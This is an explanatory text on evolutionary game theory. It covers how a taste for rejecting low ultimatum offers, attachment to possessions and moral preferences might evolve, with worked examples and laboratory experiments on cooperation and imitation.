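Suppose proposers and responders come from separate populations, and each pair has 10 to divide. A proposer offers either 5 or 2, and if the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers want only money. Some responders are accepters, who take any offer, and others are rejecters, who enjoy turning down an offer of 2.

If proposers can see a responder's type, they offer 5 to rejecters and 2 to accepters. New responders therefore copy rejecters. If a tenth of responders leave every year and newcomers choose mentors in proportion to earnings, rejecters grow from 1 percent to half of the population in about 40 years, without ever having to reject an offer.

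If types are hidden, proposers know only the share *r* of responders who are rejecters. A fair offer earns a proposer 5 for certain, while a low offer earns 8(1 − *r*) on average. Proposers therefore make the fair offer only if *r* is above 3/8.

| | Rejecters earn | Accepters earn |
|---|---|---|
| **Visible types** | 5 | 2 |
| **Hidden types, rejecters above 3/8** | 5 | 5 |
| **Hidden types, rejecters below 3/8** | 0 | 2 |

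When rejecters make up less than 3/8 of responders, they earn nothing, so nobody copies them and they die out. Above 3/8, both types earn the same, and their shares change only by chance. If half of the responders are rejecters, their share is about four times as likely to drift below 3/8 as to reach 100%.

Mistakes by proposers add to the danger. If one proposer in a hundred offers 2 by accident, responders who accept such offers average 4.97 and those who reject them average 4.95, so selection slowly favours accepters. In a similar game with inherited strategies, John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found in 1995 that fair offers could last only if responders' behaviour was much noisier than proposers', since such noise keeps bringing rejecters back.

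Responders in experiments reject low offers often enough to make fair offers profitable. If half of them reject an offer of 2 out of 10, a proposer who makes it averages only 4, compared with 5 from an equal split that is accepted. An equal split is therefore weak evidence of generosity, since a proposer who cares only about money would offer it too, but the rejections still need explaining.

Güth and Yaari's 1992 explanation of reciprocity relied on a game in which, as Alger and Weibull note, the players knew each other's preferences. Huck and Oechssler doubt that this is usually realistic, because every responder would like to pass for a rejecter. They therefore asked whether rejecters could succeed when preferences are hidden.

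### How small groups can favour rejecters

Huck and Oechssler's model has only one population. Everyone plays everyone else twice, once as proposer and once as responder. Suppose that the amounts are the same as before, a group has one rejecter, and everyone makes low offers.

| People in the group | Rejecter's total | Each accepter's total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 22 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 40 | 42 |

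The rejecter gives up 2 in every encounter as responder. But the rejecter is the only person who never makes an offer to a rejecter, and so earns 8 more than the others as proposer. In a group of four, this outweighs the 6 that the rejecter gives up in total.

In general, rejecters do better when the group has fewer people than 10 divided by the low offer. This limit is five people for a low offer of 2 and 100 for a low offer of 0.10. Huck and Oechssler prove that in groups below the limit, fair offers prevail in the long run under any process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster.

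Large populations can also reach this result if people interact in groups that split when they become too big. Earnings are still compared across the whole population. If groups always stay below the limit and mutations are very rare, nearly all offers are fair. If groups can exceed the limit, some groups may make fair offers while others make low offers and accept them.

Huck and Oechssler find the opposite result when strategies are inherited. In a population that makes fair offers and rejects low ones, people who make fair offers but accept anything can enter without doing worse than the others. Once they are common, people who make low offers do better than everyone else. Rejecters can still spread in a small group, but fair offers return only if another mutation introduces someone who makes them. When preferences are inherited, proposers start making fair offers as soon as there are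 enough rejecters.

The advantage in this model disappears when roles are permanent. A responder who rejects an offer hurts a proposer, but new responders compare that responder with other responders, who lose nothing from the rejection.

Groups can still help rejecters in another way. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* finds that a preference for punishing can survive in separate groups, even if preferences are hidden and groups form at random, provided people adjust their behaviour to the mix of preferences in their group.

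For example, suppose that each village has three responders, whom newcomers replace by copying mentors from anywhere and settling at random. Proposers know how many rejecters live in a village but not who they are, so they make fair offers if there are at least two. If *r* is the share of rejecters among all responders, average earnings are

rejecter: 5(1 − (1 − r)²),

accepter: 2 + 3r².

Rejecters earn more than accepters once *r* is above one quarter. They are more likely to live in a village with enough rejecters to secure fair offers, because each rejecter counts towards that number. With two responders per village, one rejecter is enough, so rejecters spread from any starting share.

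In the haystack model, too, punishers either vanish or take over. People who like to reward kindness can invade a selfish population, but they survive only alongside selfish people. The presence of rewarders also helps punishers, who then displace everyone else.

### Attachment to possessions

Indirect evolution may also explain the endowment effect, in which people often demand more for something they own than they would pay for it. Oechssler (2018), in *Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, summarises a model developed with Huck and Georg Kirchsteiger in which people's attachment to what they own helps them bargain.

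Suppose a goat is worth 4 to its owner and 10 to a buyer, and they agree on the price halfway between, which is 7. The owner gains 3. If the buyer can see that the owner feels the goat is worth 6, the price rises to 8 and the owner's material gain rises to 4. New owners then copy this attachment.

Buyers can gain from a similar reluctance to part with money. If the goat feels worth only 8 to the buyer, the price falls back to 7. Neither side then gains from its bias, and they miss any trade that would have gained them less than 4 in total.

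Attachment also lowers an owner's earnings in markets where nobody bargains. If the price is fixed at 5, an unattached owner sells and gains 1, but an owner who feels that the goat is worth 6 keeps it and gains nothing. With these numbers, attachment raises the owner's earnings only if more than half of the sales involve bargaining.

Gueth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, show that the preferences that survive depend on the mixture of games people play, and acknowledge that we don't know what that mixture was. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, similarly study two ways of dividing money instead of one, and limit how much a person's preferences can differ between them.

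### Do people cooperate more when actions are complements?

Experiments can test whether people have the preferences that these models predict, or whether people copy successful people, as the models assume. An hour-long experiment can't show preferences evolving, so Huck and Oechssler use the approach to explain the preferences people bring to the laboratory, not what they learn there.

The models in which visible altruism succeeds with complements and spite with substitutes suggest that people might cooperate more with complements. Potters and Suetens (2009) point out in *Cooperation in Experimental Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes* that Julio Rotemberg had also found an advantage for altruism with complements in 1994, in relations between people at work.

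Potters and Suetens tested how 110 students behaved in the two kinds of games. Each student played 30 paid rounds with the same partner and chose a number from 0 to 28 in each round. Both games had a payoff of 27.71 in equilibrium and 41.94 from full cooperation. The best reply rose with the partner's choice in one game and fell equally steeply in the other. The instructions did not mention prices or quantities, terms that might have influenced the students.

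On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium and 1 is full cooperation, students averaged 0.45 with complements and 0.20 with substitutes. In each condition, 11 pairs reached stable full cooperation, but this took an average of 7 rounds with complements and 14 with substitutes. The remaining pairs averaged 0.20 with complements and −0.08 with substitutes.

Heller and Winter cite this result as support for their theory of biased beliefs, which predicts that efficient outcomes are easier to sustain with complements. Altruistic preferences could also explain the result. But Potters and Suetens offer an explanation that does not require students to have different preferences or beliefs in the two games.

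Two players who want only money would both choose 14 in equilibrium, while full cooperation means choosing 25.5. Suppose that one player always chooses 25.5 and the other wants only money. The selfish player's best reply is 17.4 with complements but 10.6 with substitutes. On a scale where 14 is 0 and 25.5 is 1, the pair's average cooperation is about 0.65 with complements and 0.35 with substitutes, so the same mixture of cooperative and selfish people looks more cooperative with complements.

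The first round should show preferences most clearly, because students have not yet learned anything about their partners. Average cooperation in that round was 0.34 with complements and 0.23 with substitutes, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the last round, students averaged 0.12 with complements and −0.26 with substitutes. The signs of these averages could reflect altruism and spite, but selfishness could also produce them. Two selfish players who each expected the other to go on cooperating would average 0.30 with complements and −0.30 with substitutes. Most fully cooperative pairs stopped cooperating in the last few rounds, which also suggests that they had been cooperating to keep their partners cooperative.

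The difference between the games depends on how long people expect to play. In *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016) had 160 students play the positive-externality versions of the same games, in which higher choices help the other player. After each round, there was a 90 percent chance of another. Students played at least 20 of these repeated games and changed partners between them.

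The average choice was 18.70 with complements and 19.09 with substitutes, a statistically insignificant difference. Full cooperation was more common with substitutes. In the last ten games, it accounted for about 40 percent of choices with substitutes and 25 percent with complements.

Mermer and colleagues attribute this to the risk of cooperating. A player who cooperates fully while their partner exploits them as much as possible earns 10.71 with substitutes but only 5.89 with complements. The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes* (2021), reports that substitutes lose their initial advantage during a game because players follow a partner's cooperative moves more readily with complements.

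Neither experiment rules out evolved altruism or spite. But when play is repeated, even selfish people have reasons to cooperate that the evolutionary models of single encounters leave out, so cooperation in these games is weak evidence of the players' preferences.

### Do people have moral preferences?

*Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* measures preferences more directly. In this experiment, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) used six Prisoner's Dilemmas in which one player moves first, six ultimatum games, and six trust games, in which one person can invest and the other can return some of the proceeds. They also asked participants what they expected others to do.

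They then estimated how much each person cared about money, inequality and the moral concern of *homo moralis*, who asks what would happen if the other person acted the same way. Leaving aside their adjustment for attitudes to risk, they assumed that people maximise the expected value of

(1 − κ)·(own payoff) − α·(amount behind) − β·(amount ahead) + κ·(own payoff if both used the same strategy).

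A positive *α* means a person dislikes earning less than the other player. A positive *β* means they dislike earning more, and a negative *β* means they enjoy it. The weight *κ* measures moral concern.

Watching people give money away isn't enough to separate altruism from this moral concern, because either motive can lead someone to give everything when each unit given becomes three for the recipient. In the sequential games, expectations help distinguish the two motives. A person who cares only about the moral test makes the same choice whatever they expect the other player to do, whereas someone who cares about the actual division of money has to take those expectations into account.

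Most participants' choices were compatible with some moral concern. Adding moral concern to the model improved predictions of choices that van Leeuwen and Alger had not used in their estimates. It improved the model about as much as adding familiar motives such as altruism, dislike of inequality and reciprocity.

In the 2021 version, two types described the participants well. One combined moral concern with a dislike of inequality, and the other combined it with spite. In the published version, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) report that two or three types do, all with a moral concern.

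This fits the prediction that moral preferences can evolve when people tend to meet others of their own type. The theory also predicts how strong the moral concern should be, but the experiment could not test this because it did not measure how often participants met people like themselves outside the laboratory. Parents who teach morality because they value it, whether or not it raises material payoffs, could also produce the same preferences.

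The spite is also compatible with evolution, since a 2020 model by Alger, Weibull and Laurent Lehmann predicts self-interest and morality combined with either goodwill or ill will towards others. But a theory that allows both is harder to refute with estimates like these.

Moral concern of this kind doesn't explain why people reject low offers. If both players used the same strategy, rejecting an offer would only destroy money they could have divided. A dislike of being behind can explain these rejections. Someone without moral concern who is offered 2 while the proposer keeps 8 would reject if *α* were above one third, because the loss from being 6 behind, 6*α*, would exceed the 2. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that many participants disliked being behind.

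The estimates apply most directly to people who might take either role, because participants knew they were equally likely to move first or second. The experiment doesn't show how someone who is always a responder would apply the moral test.

### Do people copy the successful?

The assumption that people copy successful members of their own population needs a different test. In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) compared this kind of copying with copying one's opponents. They assigned each of 162 participants to one of three roles for 60 rounds. In every round, three sellers, one from each role, met in a market and each chose one of five actions. Participants did not know how their payoffs depended on their choices, so they had good reason to learn from others.

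Some participants saw what people in their own role had done and earned in other markets. Others saw only the actions and earnings of their current opponents, and a third group saw both. If people copy successful players in their own role, behaviour should approach the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone earns 900. If they copy successful opponents, profits should fall to zero, as in Vega-Redondo's result.

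The table compares these predictions with average profits in the last 30 rounds. For the simulations, Apesteguia and colleagues assumed that four times in five people copied the best action they saw, and that otherwise they chose at random.

| Whom participants could see | Long-run prediction | Simulated profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues in the same role | 900 | 855 | 805 |
| Both | Between the other two | 591 | 691 |
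| Opponents | 0 | 205 | 605 |

The order of the profits matches the theory, whereas many other theories of learning predict no difference. But the differences are much smaller than in the simulations, so people were probably doing more than copying.

Individual choices also suggest a mixture. In 58.3 percent of cases, participants either copied the most successful action they had seen or kept their own action, compared with the 34.6 percent expected if they had chosen at random with the same overall frequencies. About a tenth of participants followed this pattern more than 80 percent of the time. Participants were more likely to copy when the successful action had earned much more than their own, as Schlag's rules predict.

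Participants copied opponents more readily than colleagues. They chose an action they had not just seen 41.5 percent of the time when they could see only colleagues, compared with 33.1 percent when they could see only opponents. This fits poorly with the mentor rule, which assumes that people copy only members of their own population. However, all three roles in this experiment had the same payoffs, although participants did not know this at first. Copying an opponent would usually be less successful where payoffs differ between roles, as they do for buyers and sellers.

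The experiment supports copying as a way of spreading actions but, like Malawski's, does not test whether people copy preferences.

Competitive outcomes can also arise for reasons other than copying. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues showed that small differences in sellers' costs should stop imitation from leading to the competitive outcome, then ran another experiment. The competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well, so low profits alone do not show that people are imitating in the way the theory assumes.
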